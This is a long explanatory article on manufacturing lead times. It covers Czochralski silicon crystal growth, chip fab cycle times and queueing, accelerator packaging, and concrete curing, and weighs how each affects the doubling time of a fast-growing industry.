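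*Study of Flow Pattern Defects and Oxidation Induced Stacking Faults in Czochralski* (2023) compares five slices from a 300 mm crystal pulled at different speeds. The three slices grown at about 0.75 mm a minute had roughly five to eight times as many void-related defects as the two grown at about 0.35 mm a minute. The sample is small, but Voronkov's theory also predicts more of these defects at higher speeds.

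Because defects depend on the ratio of pulling speed (v) to temperature gradient (G), a steeper gradient permits a higher speed. Von Ammon and colleagues pulled a four-inch crystal while gradually slowing down, then cut it lengthwise and etched it to see where the defects stopped. The highest speed without these defects was 0.6 mm a minute with a plain molybdenum shield and 1.0 mm a minute with a water-cooled one. Keeping the ratio right throughout the crystal is difficult because the edge cools faster than the centre, so G varies across every slice while v is the same. Conditions also change as the crystal lengthens and the melt runs down. Whether stress shifts the critical ratio is also unsettled. Shirai (2019), in *Interpretation of the Formation Volume of Defects in Crystal Growth*, cites estimates that the stresses, at most about 10 megapascals, are too small to matter, but considers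 the underlying theory worth revisiting.

Kim describes an alternative to slow pulling, in which a grower pulls the crystal three or four times faster than usual so that it cools quickly through the range where voids form, between 1,150 and 1,080 °C. The voids are then numerous but small, and heating the finished wafers removes those near the surface, where the circuits go. This shortens each crystal's time in the furnace but adds a separate heat treatment, and leftover vacancies may cause trouble during later processing.

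### Recharging, ribbons and wafers from gas

A furnace grows crystal for only part of the time it is in use. Lan and colleagues describe a typical puller of 2009 that took 30 hours to grow a crystal from a 100 kg charge but averaged only about 2 kg an hour. A full cycle must therefore have taken about 50 hours, including about 20 for loading, melting, cooling and cleaning.

Recharging recovers many of those hours. The operator removes the finished crystal through a valve, drops fresh polysilicon into the hot crucible and starts again. The furnace maker Kayex developed this method for a US government solar programme between 1977 and 1980. Johnson (1980), in *Continuous Czochralski Growth*, reports runs of up to 109 hours and up to ten crystals from one crucible, whereas operators had normally replaced the crucible after each crystal. The cost of turning polysilicon into crystal fell from at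 least $51 per kilogram to about $16. Reducing the time a crystal takes to freeze was much harder than eliminating the wait between crystals, and the only technical goal Kayex missed was growing 15 cm crystals at 10 cm an hour.

Solar manufacturers widely adopted recharging. Continuous pulling adds silicon while the crystal grows, which allows a shallow crucible and a longer crystal than one charge could produce. According to *Cz Monocrystalline Silicon Production*, it is still used only on a small scale because it is complex. Most impurities tend to stay in the liquid when silicon freezes, so they build up in the melt with each addition. Recharging has the same problem, but the operator can start again with a new crucible.

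By 2023 single crystals had an estimated 97% of the market for silicon solar cells, although Lan and colleagues had earlier thought it seemed inevitable that single crystals would lose market share to casting. A casting furnace freezes a block of several hundred kilograms from the bottom up, without having to form a single crystal, and in 2009 it produced about 7 kg an hour. The likely reasons single crystals gained share are better cells and faster, larger pullers. Lan and colleagues had noted that one more percentage point of cell efficiency cuts the cost of a cell by about 7%.

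In horizontal ribbon growth, a machine draws a thin sheet of crystal sideways off the surface of the melt. Heat escapes through the broad top face and crosses less than a millimetre of silicon, so the sheet can move much faster than a Czochralski crystal. Noronha and Ydstie (2021), in *Weak Stefan Formulation for Bulk Crystal Growth with Non-smooth Interfaces*, simulated speeds of 0.3 to 0.9 mm a second (18 to 54 mm a minute). Experimenters had run into a speed limit that kept the method from reaching industrial output and that earlier models could not explain. In the simulation, heat conduction alone produces such a limit, and cooling with gas jets raises it more than removing the same amount of heat by radiation.

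Faster growth also doesn't guarantee more output. A ribbon 150 mm wide, moving at 30 mm a minute, yields 0.27 m² of sheet an hour. A 210 mm crystal growing at 1.8 mm a minute, cut into a wafer every 0.2 mm, yields about 12 m² an hour, even if trimming the round slices to squares wastes a third. Ribbon saves the silicon that a saw turns to dust, but matching one crystal puller would take more than forty ribbon lines. Some companies sold panels made from vertical ribbons until cheaper conventional wafers drove them out of the market.

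Growing wafers directly from gas would avoid both melting and sawing. The manufacturer deposits silicon on a reusable crystal, so that the new layer copies the crystal's atomic pattern, and then peels the layer off. A Siemens rod thickens by about 0.95 mm an hour on each side, and at that rate a 0.15 mm wafer would take under ten minutes. The layer has to be a single crystal, so in practice it probably grows more slowly. Even at the Siemens rate, matching the puller in the last example would require growing about 85 wafers at once. Companies such as NexWafe in Germany have worked on the method, but it has not displaced pulling. It could replace most of a week in reactors and pullers with a step of minutes or hours, which would appeal to an industry in a hurry, but solar manufacturers today have little reason to pay for that speed.

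### What slow crystals cost in furnaces

The main steps, for a crystal two metres long, take about as long as this:

| Step | Solar grade | Chip grade |
|---|---|---|
| Smelting, reaction and distillation | Hours each, as a flow | Hours each, as a flow |
| Deposition on rods | 3–5 days | 5½–7 days |
| Loading, melting and cooling in the puller | Up to 20 hours | Up to 20 hours |
| Growing the crystal | 18–35 hours | About 80 hours |

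This delay alone has little effect on the doubling time. A week's wait adds only about five days even when all capital has to wait, and crystals are a small part of what an industry builds. The number of furnaces needed has a larger effect.

A 210 mm crystal growing at 1.8 mm a minute gains 8.7 kg an hour. If growth takes up 70% of the puller's time, which is plausible with recharging, the puller averages about 6 kg an hour, three times the 2009 figure. China produced 1.3 million tonnes of polysilicon in 2025, according to IEA PVPS, the International Energy Agency's solar programme. Turning all of it into crystals would take about 25,000 pullers at this rate, compared with about 74,000 at the 2009 rate.

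Chip crystals grow slowly but need few furnaces, because chips use so little silicon. Wacker's *Annual Report 2022* estimates world sales of chip wafers at 115 billion square centimetres a year. At 0.7 mm thick, these weigh about 19,000 tonnes. A 300 mm crystal growing at 0.35 mm a minute gains 3.5 kg an hour, so about a thousand furnaces could supply the world if they grew crystal 60% of the time. If half the crystal is wasted, it would take about two thousand.

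If solar crystals had to grow as slowly as chip crystals, at 0.4 mm a minute instead of 1.8, growth would take 4.5 times as long and the whole furnace cycle about 3.5 times as long. In an industry with k = 1 where pullers make up 2% of the capital (an invented but plausible share), the extra pullers would add 4.9% to the capital needed for the same output. The doubling time would rise by 12 days, from 0.69 to 0.73 years. The crystals would also be ready 65 hours later, but this would add less than two days to the doubling time even if all capital had to wait for them.

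Those 12 days stay the same however productive the other machines become, because the extra pullers add a fixed amount to the capital needed per unit of output. They add little to a doubling time of eight months, but they lengthen the three-week doubling time at k = 12 by more than half. Even if every other machine required no capital, the doubling time would be five days with the fast pullers and about seventeen with the slow ones.

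## Making chips on the wafer

Making leading-edge chips on a polished silicon wafer usually takes about four months in a chip factory, or fab. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the Japanese start-up Rapidus puts the typical figure at 120 days for 2-nanometre chips. Rapidus markets itself on speed, so it has a reason to overstate how long other fabs take, but the US Semiconductor Industry Association gave a similar range of 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips in 2021. Machines work on the wafer for perhaps a third of its time in the fab. It waits for the rest, mostly because fabs keep their expensive machines as busy as they can.

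### One layer at a time

A fab builds a chip in layers, repeating roughly the same steps for each one. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer, or fire atoms into the wafer to change how it conducts. They coat the wafer with a light-sensitive resist, and a lithography machine shines ultraviolet light onto it through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. A developer washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine removes the uncovered material. Machines then strip off the remaining resist, clean and measure the wafer, and often heat it to repair the crystal or drive a reaction. The wafer then returns to many of the same machines for the next layer.

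A wafer can go through up to 1,400 steps, according to the industry association's figures, quoted by the engineering site EmbeddedRelated. A fab can work on thousands of wafers at once, but each layer sits on the one below, so the steps for any one wafer have to happen in order. Spread over 120 days, 1,400 steps average about two hours each, though many take far less. The fastest lithography machines, for example, expose 200 to 300 wafers an hour, or one every 12 to 18 seconds.

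Fabs measure their speed in days per mask layer. In 2017 Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gave an average of 1 to 1.5 days. EmbeddedRelated calls this slightly optimistic and suggests 1 to 2. The estimates it collects put the number of layers at 40 to 50 for 28-nanometre chips, about 60 for the 14- and 10-nanometre generations, and 80 to 85 for 7-nanometre chips. At 1.5 days per layer, a 28-nanometre chip takes 60 to 75 days and a chip with 80 layers takes 120.

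The number of layers would have risen further without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. EUV machines use a shorter wavelength, so they can print in one exposure a pattern that older machines had to split between several masks. *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a talk by a Rapidus executive (Ishimaru, 2024), shows the number of EUV masks increasing 6.5-fold between the 7- and 3-nanometre generations. The total number of masks at 2 nanometres is harder to establish, but 120 days would correspond to about 80 layers at the usual pace.

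Memory makers say less about their cycle times, so the figure used here for memory is the industry association's 2021 average for all chips, 12 weeks. Cycle times may have lengthened since. *From Latency to Reaction* (2025), from SEMI, the trade body for chip equipment and materials, estimates that they have grown by 14.8% a year since 2020. That seems too fast, because it would turn an average of 12 weeks in 2021 into nearly 21 by 2025, longer than Rapidus's figure for some of the most complex chips.

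### Why wafers wait

A fab's X-factor is the total cycle time divided by the raw process time, which is the time a wafer would need if it never had to queue. ITRS's *Factory Integration* (2007), a chapter of the chip industry's former technology roadmap, gives an example in which a layer takes 1.6 days, including half a day of processing, for an X-factor of 3.2. EmbeddedRelated puts the usual range at 3 to 5.

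Kingman's formula, after the mathematician John Kingman, gives the approximate average wait at a single machine:

waiting time/process time ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2

Here ρ is the machine's utilisation, the fraction of time it is busy. The other two terms measure irregularity: cₐ is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their average, and cₛ is the same ratio for process times. If wafers arrived at even intervals and every job took equally long, both would be zero and no wafer would wait.

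With both at 1, meaning random arrivals and very uneven process times, a wafer at a machine that is busy half the time waits about as long as the process takes. The wait is four times the process time at 80% utilisation, nine times at 90% and nineteen times at 95%. It rises steeply because a machine can only clear a queue with its spare capacity, and at 95% it has very little. The X-factor for that machine is one more than the ratio in the formula.

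Rare breakdowns are enough to make process times this uneven. In one of EmbeddedRelated's simulations, a machine finishes nine jobs out of ten in just under 22 seconds, but breakdowns of up to nearly three minutes raise the average to 30 seconds and cₛ to 1. The site also describes a fab, probably belonging to the chipmaker Skyworks, where wafers took eight times the theoretical minimum to get through lithography. Engineers found that worn components had slowed the machines. Because wafers return repeatedly to the same machines, such a backlog can delay the same wafer again on its next loop.

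A fab's overall X-factor is lower than the formula suggests for its busiest machine, because most of the other machines have more slack and several identical machines can share a queue. In 2007 the ITRS set a target X-factor of 3.1 for ordinary wafers, even with the bottleneck machine (usually lithography) in use 92% of the time.

Fabs accept the wait because wafers are cheap compared with machines. Rapidus plans to start about 25,000 wafers a month. By Little's law, a 120-day cycle means the fab would hold about 100,000 wafers at once. Finished wafers at the leading edge sell for $20,000 to $30,000, according to Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*. If the average wafer in the fab is worth half that, all the wafers there are worth $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* cites an estimate that Rapidus needs to invest ¥5 trillion, about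 $32 billion, to reach stable production.

A fast-growing industry might choose differently. Take a fab with 40 days of processing and 80 days of waiting at 90% utilisation. If it bought an eighth more machines, so that utilisation fell to 80%, the formula would reduce the wait to 36 days and the whole cycle to 76. An industry that doubles every year should pay about 9% more for chips that arrive 44 days sooner, which isn't quite enough to justify the extra machines even if they were the only cost of a chip. One that doubles every four months should pay about 28% more, and would buy them. (A smaller addition pays off at slower growth, since the first few per cent of slack save the most time.)

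### How fast priority lots move

Wafers move through a fab in lots, usually of 25. Fabs let a few urgent "hot lots" jump the queue, and their speed is the best evidence of how much of a normal lot's time is spent waiting.

For 2007, ITRS set these targets:

| Type of lot | Days per mask layer | Time for 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, 25 wafers | 1.5 | 120 days |
| Normal, 12 wafers | 1.0 | 80 days |
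| Hot (top 5%) | 0.55 | 44 days |
| Super-hot (top 1%) | 0.32 | 26 days |

JEITA's *WG8 ファクトリ・インテグレーション* (2009), a report from Japan's electronics industry association, counts the whole gap between normal and super-hot lots, 1.18 days out of 1.5 (79%), as wasted waiting. This overstates the time spent queueing, because a super-hot lot holds only about five wafers, so it needs less time at each machine, and it also skips some measurements. An ordinary hot lot can hold the full 25 wafers and still takes 63% less time than a normal lot. Queueing therefore seems to take up about two thirds of the cycle, which is consistent with an X-factor of 3.

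These are targets, but people who have worked in fabs describe similar gaps. Albert Charpentier, a designer at the chipmaker MOS Technology in the 1970s and early 1980s, told EmbeddedRelated that wafers normally took six to eight weeks and rushed ones two to three. Another engineer recalled emergency runs of as little as four days. Those chips had only about seven mask layers, so even a four-day run took more than half a day per layer.

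A fab cannot give every lot priority, because a hot lot saves time by making the others wait. INFICON's *New Metric* reports that operators often hold machines idle in advance for the most urgent lots, so that these lots never queue. Doing this for every lot would take many spare machines. Hot-lot times are therefore a guide to how fast the physics allows wafers to be processed, but fabs now hold machines idle for only a few wafers.

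### Furnaces and single-wafer machines

Most machines in a fab handle wafers one at a time, but some heating steps use furnaces that hold 100 or more. A study by engineers at SilTerra, a Malaysian maker of older types of chip, describes furnace runs of 8 to 12 hours. Growing a thick layer of oxide takes several hours even above 1,000 °C, so manufacturers compensate by treating many wafers together.

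Processing lots in batches adds waiting before and after the furnace. If a furnace holds four lots, the first to arrive has to wait for the other three. When the run ends, all four reach the next machine together and have to queue there. EmbeddedRelated simulated a small picture factory with two ovens that each take four pictures. Grouping the pictures added half an hour to a 94-minute cycle, even though no machine broke down.

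A single-wafer machine can match a furnace's output without the long runs. A furnace that treats 100 wafers in ten hours averages one every six minutes. A machine that takes six minutes per wafer would match that rate and finish a lot of 25 in two and a half hours. The process SilTerra's engineers describe has ten furnace steps in its two furnace-heavy stages, so doing those steps on single-wafer machines would cut about three days from a cycle of 45 to 60 days. Any larger gain has to come from shorter queues.

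Smaller lots also reduce waiting. A wafer spends 12 seconds in a lithography machine, then has to wait for the other 24 in its lot before it can move on. In a lot of 12, it would wait for only 11 others. However, smaller lots make machines change settings more often, which uses up some of their capacity.

Rapidus is combining both ideas. It plans to process wafers one at a time at every step in the fab, and it claims a cycle of 50 days for normal production and 15 for hot lots. Ishimaru supports the approach with a simulation published in 2000, in which switching to single-wafer machines cut the cycle time by 40%, and combining that switch with a reduction in lot size from 25 wafers to 13 cut it by 60%. Going from 120 days to 50 is a 58% reduction, close to the simulation's result, but a simulation that old is weak evidence about a 2-nanometre fab.

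The early results are encouraging but don't yet test the claim. Rapidus had working 2-nanometre transistors by 10 July 2025, 12 days after the first lot entered the fab, according to Converge Digest. But a new fab has almost no queue, and a test transistor needs fewer layers of wiring than a finished chip. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Rapidus had not published a yield (the share of chips that work) and had no customer committed to large volumes. Mass production is due to begin in the second half of fiscal 2027. Futurum also treats halving total turnaround as a target that testing has yet to confirm.

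The 15-day figure looks especially ambitious. It allows about 15 minutes for each of 1,400 steps, including transport, and for 80 layers it is 40% below the ITRS target for super-hot lots. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* notes that some single-wafer machines have lower throughput than batch machines and that the equipment costs more, so production could even slow down. If a single-wafer step takes 12 minutes instead of six, the fab has to buy twice as many of those machines to maintain the same output.

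### From finished wafer to working accelerator

After finishing a wafer of AI accelerators, the kind of processor that runs large AI models, the manufacturer tests the chips, cuts them apart, mounts the good ones in packages and tests them again. The industry association allowed up to six weeks for these steps in 2021. Simpler chips take less time, and one manufacturer, Pericom, reported three weeks or less in 2013.

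The package also contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of thinned memory chips connected vertically through the silicon. Stacking adds steps after the memory wafers leave the fab, and manufacturers have to test the chips along the way because one bad chip can spoil a whole stack. In the packaging method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), manufacturers place the memory stacks next to the processor on a piece of silicon that links them, and attach the assembly to a base.

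Memory and processor wafers can go through their fabs at the same time, so their cycle times do not add up. If memory wafers take 12 weeks, manufacturers have about five weeks to stack and test the memory before the processor wafers are ready. The timeline is then roughly as follows:

| Stage | Time taken | Days since the processor wafer started |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafer | 120 days | 120 |
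| Memory wafers and stacking, in parallel | 12 weeks, plus up to 5 for stacking | By about 120 |
| Packaging and final test | Up to 6 weeks | Up to 162 |

Growing the crystal adds about a week and a half at the start. A bare wafer becomes a working accelerator in a little over five months if it doesn't have to queue between stages. In 2025, however, SEMI reported that a shortage of CoWoS capacity was leaving semi-finished wafers in storage. HBM uses more than three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so expanding its supply takes more fab capacity as well as more packaging.

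If making the processors took 50 days and packaging took three weeks, the total could fall to 71 days, but only if the memory also arrived sooner. If the memory wafers took 12 weeks, they would still be in their fab when the processors were ready. Rapidus plans to package chips on the same site as its fab. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets 2nm mass production in 2027* says this should shorten the time between the two stages.

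### Are chips the bottleneck?

A reader had suggested to Binder that doubling leading-edge chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that the chip sector is small enough to get around long lead times by expanding, but admitted not having looked into it in detail and allowed that a chip bottleneck might be hidden in the data for a broader sector. The reader was not convinced, because the answer depends on whether extra spending can rapidly expand such a complex industry.

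We can use the small-share equation to test the part of this about manufacturing time. The shares of 1% and 10% below are invented. The 10% share is meant to be pessimistic, as is the assumption that the fab spends a chip's whole cost on the first day, since in practice it spends the money over the whole cycle. The table gives the industry's doubling time in days.

| Copies per year (k) | Chips' share of capital | No delay | 71-day delay | 162-day delay |
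|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 253 | 254 | 254 |
| 1 | 10% | 253 | 258 | 266 |
| 12 | 1% | 21 | 23 | 30 |
| 12 | 10% | 21 | 30 | 45 |

Binder's argument holds well at k = 1, where the five months it takes to make chips today add a day or two to the doubling time if chips are 1% of capital, and about two weeks if they are 10%. Even if chips were the only kind of capital, the doubling time would be just under a year. The argument is much weaker at k = 12, because chip production takes 30% of all output if chips are 1% of capital and 58% if they are 10%.

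The cost of computing could slow growth far more than the manufacturing delay. Binder assumes that an AI worker needs about as much computing as a human brain, and concedes that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth strongly, though probably not for long. Suppose chips start at 1% of capital, with k = 1, and then become a thousand times as expensive relative to everything else. Total capital per unit of output rises elevenfold, and the doubling time goes from about eight months to 7.6 years. The 162-day manufacturing delay adds only about three more months.

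Expansion also requires time to build new fabs and the machines inside them, which the 162 days do not include. This is most concerning for chips that depend on EUV lithography. Many of the chips in motors, vehicles and factory equipment are older types that need fewer layers and no EUV machines, so an industry short of leading-edge fabs could still make more of them.

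## Curing concrete

Nearly all new fabs and factories stand on concrete. A crew can pour a foundation in hours, but it then has to wait days before the concrete can carry much weight. Cement hardens by reacting with water, not by drying, so concrete that dries out too soon stops gaining strength.

Concrete is gravel and sand held together by cement paste. Portland cement, the ordinary kind, consists mostly of two calcium silicates. One reacts with water within days and supplies most of the early strength, while the other takes weeks or months. Both form calcium silicate hydrate, a gel that grows outwards from each cement grain until it meets the gel from neighbouring grains and binds the mass together. The gel also encloses the unreacted core of each grain, so water has to diffuse through a thickening shell to reach it, which slows the reaction.

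Eurocode 2, the European design standard for concrete, has a formula for the resulting strength curve, which the engineering software library Blueprints reproduces:

strength at t days/strength at 28 days = e^(s × (1 − √(28/t)))

The number s depends on the cement. The curve below is for 20 °C and uses values from a notebook on the coding site Observable.

| Cement | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days | 28 days |
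|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid-hardening (s = 0.20) | 42% | 66% | 82% | 100% |
| Ordinary (s = 0.25) | 34% | 60% | 78% | 100% |
| Slow (s = 0.38) | 20% | 46% | 68% | 100% |

Individual mixes vary more than this, especially in the first days. Baten, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *BOxCrete*, measured the strength of 123 mixes at five ages. One with 0.25 kg of water per kilogram of cement and cement substitutes reached about 15 megapascals (MPa) after one day and 41 after three. Another with 0.35 kg of water reached only 5 and 22. (One MPa is a load of about 10 kg on every square centimetre.)

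### Why 28 days

The figure of 28 days comes from testing. Engineers usually specify the strength that sample cylinders must reach at that age, and the American Concrete Institute says its building code also uses 28 days unless the construction documents name another age. The National Precast Concrete Association, which represents American makers of factory-cast concrete, calls the age arbitrary and complains that some specifiers forbid installing parts before then. It says concrete reaches about 75% of its 28-day strength in a week, and that some mixes reach 34 MPa, a common 28-day requirement, within 24 hours. The association's members would gain from looser rules, but it is hard to dispute their main point that a part is ready when it is strong enough for its next load.

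On a building site that usually happens in stages. A wall has to support itself before the crew can remove the mould, or formwork, and it has to be stronger before anyone piles earth against it. The first few days are an occupying delay, because the formwork can't be used elsewhere until it is removed. But formwork is cheap compared with a crystal furnace, and the rest of the curing ties up only the concrete itself.

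### Trading temperature for time

Builders can estimate the strength of concrete in place from its temperature record. This is the maturity method, which converts each hour of curing into the equivalent number of hours at a reference temperature. Carino, Knab and Clifton (1992), in *Applicability of the Maturity Method to High-Performance Concrete*, give the usual conversion factor, which follows from the Arrhenius equation:

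factor = e^((E/R) × (1/T₀ − 1/T))

Here T is the temperature of the concrete and T₀ the reference temperature, both in kelvin. With an activation energy E of 40 kilojoules per mole, the factor for 60 °C (333 K) against 20 °C (293 K) is

e^(4,811 × (0.003411 − 0.003002)) = e^1.97 ≈ 7.2

so one day at 60 °C is equivalent to about a week at 20 °C. NRMCA's *Maturity Methods to Estimate Concrete Strength* (2021), a guide from the American ready-mixed concrete industry, suggests 42 kilojoules per mole for the most common Portland cement, which raises the factor to 7.9. Cold has the opposite effect, and at 10 °C concrete takes nearly twice as long as at 20 °C.

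The result is sensitive to E. Carino and colleagues cite measured values from 30 to 64 for conventional concrete, which would make a day at 60 °C equivalent to anywhere from four days to more than three weeks at 20 °C. Cement is also a mixture of compounds that react at different speeds, so E is only a fitted number, and extrapolating it to high temperatures is risky. With E at 40, the formula predicts that hydration is 16 times as fast at 80 °C as at 20 °C. *A Review of the Effects of Raw Material Compositions and Steam Curing* (Zhou, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) cites a measured increase of only about five times, and other studies in which extra heat helps much less above 60 °C. A likely reason is that the gel shells form sooner and water then has to diffuse through them.

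Contractors use the method to decide when to remove formwork or tighten the steel cables in some slabs. NRMCA recommends a separate strength test before any operation where a mistake would be dangerous, because a temperature sensor cannot detect that a batch contains too much water.

### What heat costs

Heat makes concrete stronger at first but usually weaker later. Chini, Muszynski and colleagues (2003) measured this loss of strength in *Determination of the Maximum Placement and Curing Temperatures in Mass Concrete*, a study for Florida's transport department. In their first test, they put freshly cast cylinders of plain Portland cement concrete straight into hot water. After 28 days, cylinders kept at 23 °C had a strength of 52 MPa, compared with 34 MPa at 71 °C and 20 MPa at 93 °C. The hottest cylinders were weaker at 90 days than at three days.

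The researchers suspected that the sudden heating had partly caused the losses, so they repeated the test with water that took about two days to warm up and two weeks to cool, as the inside of a thick pour might. The losses were much smaller. The table gives average strengths in MPa for one of their two plain mixes and for a mix in which ground blast-furnace slag replaced half the cement.

| Mix and peak temperature | 7 days | 28 days | 91 days |
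|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cement, 23 °C | 41 | 46 | 50 |
| Plain cement, 71 °C | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| Plain cement, 82 °C | 38 | 38 | 39 |
| Half slag, 23 °C | 38 | 53 | 59 |
| Half slag, 71 °C | 49 | 49 | 55 |
| Half slag, 82 °C | 43 | 45 | 50 |

The heated plain concrete had almost finished hardening by the first test, so any early strength advantage over unheated concrete had already disappeared. Slag reacts slowly at low temperatures, and heating concrete that contained it to 71 °C raised the concrete's seven-day strength by more than a quarter.

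Chini and colleagues explain that in hot concrete the gel forms too fast to spread out evenly. It packs densely around the cement grains and leaves larger pores between them. Chloride from salt can then reach the reinforcing steel more easily and corrode it. In an accelerated corrosion test on the plain mix in the table, curing at 71 °C cut the time before the steel corroded from 14 days to seven. The slag mix's time fell from 64 days to 19, although a separate test of chloride penetration suggested that heat had improved that mix.

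Milder heat seems to do little harm to strength. Carino and colleagues cured very dry, strong mortars at 7, 23 and 40 °C and found no clear effect on their estimated final strength. In *Difference in Strength Development between Cement-Treated Sand and Mortar*, ordinary mortar cured at 40 °C was stronger than mortar cured at 20 °C at every age from 1 to 28 days.

Concrete that gets hotter than about 70 °C as it cures also risks delayed ettringite formation. Ettringite is a mineral that normally forms in the first hours, while the concrete is still soft enough to make room for it. In hot concrete it breaks down or fails to form, and the gel absorbs its ingredients. If the concrete later stays damp, the gel slowly releases them, and ettringite grows inside the hardened material and can crack it. According to *Assessing and Forecasting ISR-Affected Critical Infrastructure*, concrete loses about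 half its stiffness and a tenth of its strength by the time it has expanded by 0.12%. Beyond 0.5%, it can lose 85% of its stiffness and half its strength.

The damage may take many years to appear. According to the Mineral Products Association's *Delayed ettringite formation*, a British industry fact sheet, it is most common in heat-cured parts such as railway sleepers, but may also have occurred in about 60 cast-in-place bridges, foundations and similar structures in the UK. The 70 °C limit is only approximate. Zhou and colleagues cite railway concrete steam-cured below 70 °C that still showed damage after four years, while PCI's *Delayed Ettringite Formation*, from the American precast industry, says that many US manufacturers went well above the limit without harm. Composition and moisture probably explain much of the difference. *Comprehensive Utilization of Industry By-Products in Precast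 Concrete* describes tests at 80 °C in which concrete with more than 30% slag showed no delayed ettringite in four years.

A fast-growing industry might accept some of these risks. If it doubled every year, in ten years today's buildings would make up about a thousandth of the total, so cracks that appeared then would hardly slow its growth, though they could still make a building unsafe. The loss of strength matters sooner. A column made from concrete that is 15% weaker needs about 18% more cross-sectional area to carry the same load.

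### Thick pours and Hoover Dam

In thick concrete, builders have the opposite problem, because hydration releases heat faster than it can escape. Chini and colleagues report a core temperature of 93 °C in a Florida structure poured in summer. As the surface cools, it contracts around the hot core, and it tends to crack once the two differ by more than about 20 °C. Crews therefore often insulate the surface, which prevents cracks but makes the core cool more slowly. According to the bridge magazine Aspire, such precautions start at a thickness of roughly 0.9 to 1.2 m, and Texas typically limits the core temperature to 71 °C.

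The cooling time follows the thickness rule, t ≈ L²/D, where D, the thermal diffusivity of concrete, is about one square millimetre per second. A foundation loses most of its heat through the top, so L is roughly its full depth. One metre of concrete takes about 12 days to cool, and two metres take about 46. The concrete gains strength quickly, so the crew may be able to build on it before it has cooled, but they have to keep it insulated and keep checking its temperature.

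The Bureau of Reclamation's *Hoover Dam* says its engineers calculated that if the dam, on the border of Nevada and Arizona, had been built in a single pour, the concrete would have taken 125 years to cool and the stresses would have broken the dam apart. The rule gives the same time for an L of 63 m, or a wall 126 m thick that cools from both faces. The dam is about 200 m thick at the base and 14 m at the top, so 125 years is plausible.

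The engineers built the dam in separate columns, raising each one 1.5 m at a time. The columns ranged from about 18 m square at the upstream face to 8 m square at the downstream face. Crews laid one-inch steel pipe in the concrete and pumped river water through it, then chilled water from a refrigeration plant that could make 1,000 tons of ice a day, according to the Bureau of Reclamation.

The pipe totalled 582 miles (937 km). The dam contains about 2.5 million cubic metres of concrete, so each metre of pipe cooled about 2.7 cubic metres, and most of the concrete was within about a metre of a pipe. Reducing L from 63 m to 1 m cuts the cooling time by a factor of nearly 4,000, from 125 years to about 12 days. Actual cooling probably took longer, because the water warmed up as it flowed. Even so, the crews finished cooling the dam in March 1935, 21 months after pouring the first concrete,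 without having to change the chemistry or make the dam thinner.

### Faster ways to build

Thinner parts leave more choices, including some that avoid hardening altogether.

| Method | Time to usable strength | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Portland cement mix | 24 hours for 34 MPa | Costs more and heats up more |
| Steam-cured precast parts | 4–12 hours of steady heat for 30 MPa | Lower final strength; transport and joints |
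| Calcium sulfoaluminate cement | A few hours | Cost, short working time, damage from heat |
| Ultra-high-performance concrete | About 48 hours at 90 °C | Cost, shrinkage, heating equipment |
| Bolted steel frame | Once the bolts are tight | Still needs foundations and fire protection |
| Screw piles | Once in the ground | Needs suitable soil |

Precast manufacturers, who cast concrete parts in a factory, use steam mainly to free their moulds sooner. *Investigating the Impact of Fly Ash on the Strength and Micro-Structure* reports that in China, 4 to 12 hours at 50 to 70 °C usually gives the 30 MPa needed to take a part out of its mould. This fits the maturity formula, by which ten hours at 60 °C is equivalent to three days at 20 °C. After three days at 20 °C, an ordinary concrete that will average 50 MPa at 28 days has reached 30 MPa.

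Beams with tensioned steel need a strength of about 50 MPa before workers can apply the tension, and steam rarely achieves that in one shift. For concrete that will average 60 MPa at 28 days, the same calculation gives 31 hours. Longer steaming also makes the concrete more porous. Zhou and colleagues report that steam raises one-day strength by 15% to 92% but can lower 28-day strength by up to 20%. Workers usually fill the joints between parts with grout on site, so a much smaller volume of material still has to harden there.

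Calcium sulfoaluminate cement gets its early strength from ettringite, which forms much faster than silicate gel. Road crews use it for overnight repairs because the surface can usually take traffic within a few hours. It stiffens so soon that crews need additives to keep it workable, and it costs several times as much as Portland cement. Adding heat would be counterproductive because it breaks down the ettringite, partly at 60 °C and completely at 90 °C in *The Effect of Elevated Curing Temperatures on High Ye’elimite Calcium Sulfoaluminate Cement*. A thick pour could get that hot without added heat.

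Ultra-high-performance concrete contains very little water and many fine particles, and can be several times as strong as ordinary concrete. Zhou and colleagues describe samples that researchers steamed at 90 °C for 48 hours, which made the gel denser. The material shrinks as it uses up its water, mostly during this treatment. The concrete's speed advantage is therefore modest, and it mainly helps by letting designers use thinner parts.

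Building with steel avoids the wait for concrete to cure on site. A crew can bolt a steel frame together and load it the same day. The frame can stand on screw piles, which are steel shafts with spiral blades that a machine twists into the ground. Screw piles don't work in rock or very soft soil, and heavy or vibrating machines generally need a heavy concrete block under them. In a light building on screw piles, only the floor slab has to harden, and builders can put up the walls and roof in the meantime.

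### Mixes designed by machine

Replacing cement with slag or fly ash (from coal power stations) cuts carbon emissions but usually slows early hardening. Some concrete producers have turned to machine learning to balance such competing goals. Meta (2025) worked with the cement company Amrize and the University of Illinois to develop a model that predicts how untried mixes will gain strength over time and suggests which to test next. The university cast and crushed samples and fed the results back into the model. After two rounds and minor human adjustments, the mixes hardened faster than standard low-carbon ones. The builders then tested slabs for finish and used one mix in part of a data centre in Rosemount, Minnesota.

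According to the construction magazine ENR, the Rosemount mix reaches 28 MPa 43% faster than before and has 35% less embodied carbon. If the earlier mix took a week, the new one would take four or five days, depending on whether "43% faster" means 43% less time or a 43% higher rate. The gain is useful but much smaller than the one from steam curing, and part of it only offsets the slower curing of earlier low-carbon mixes.

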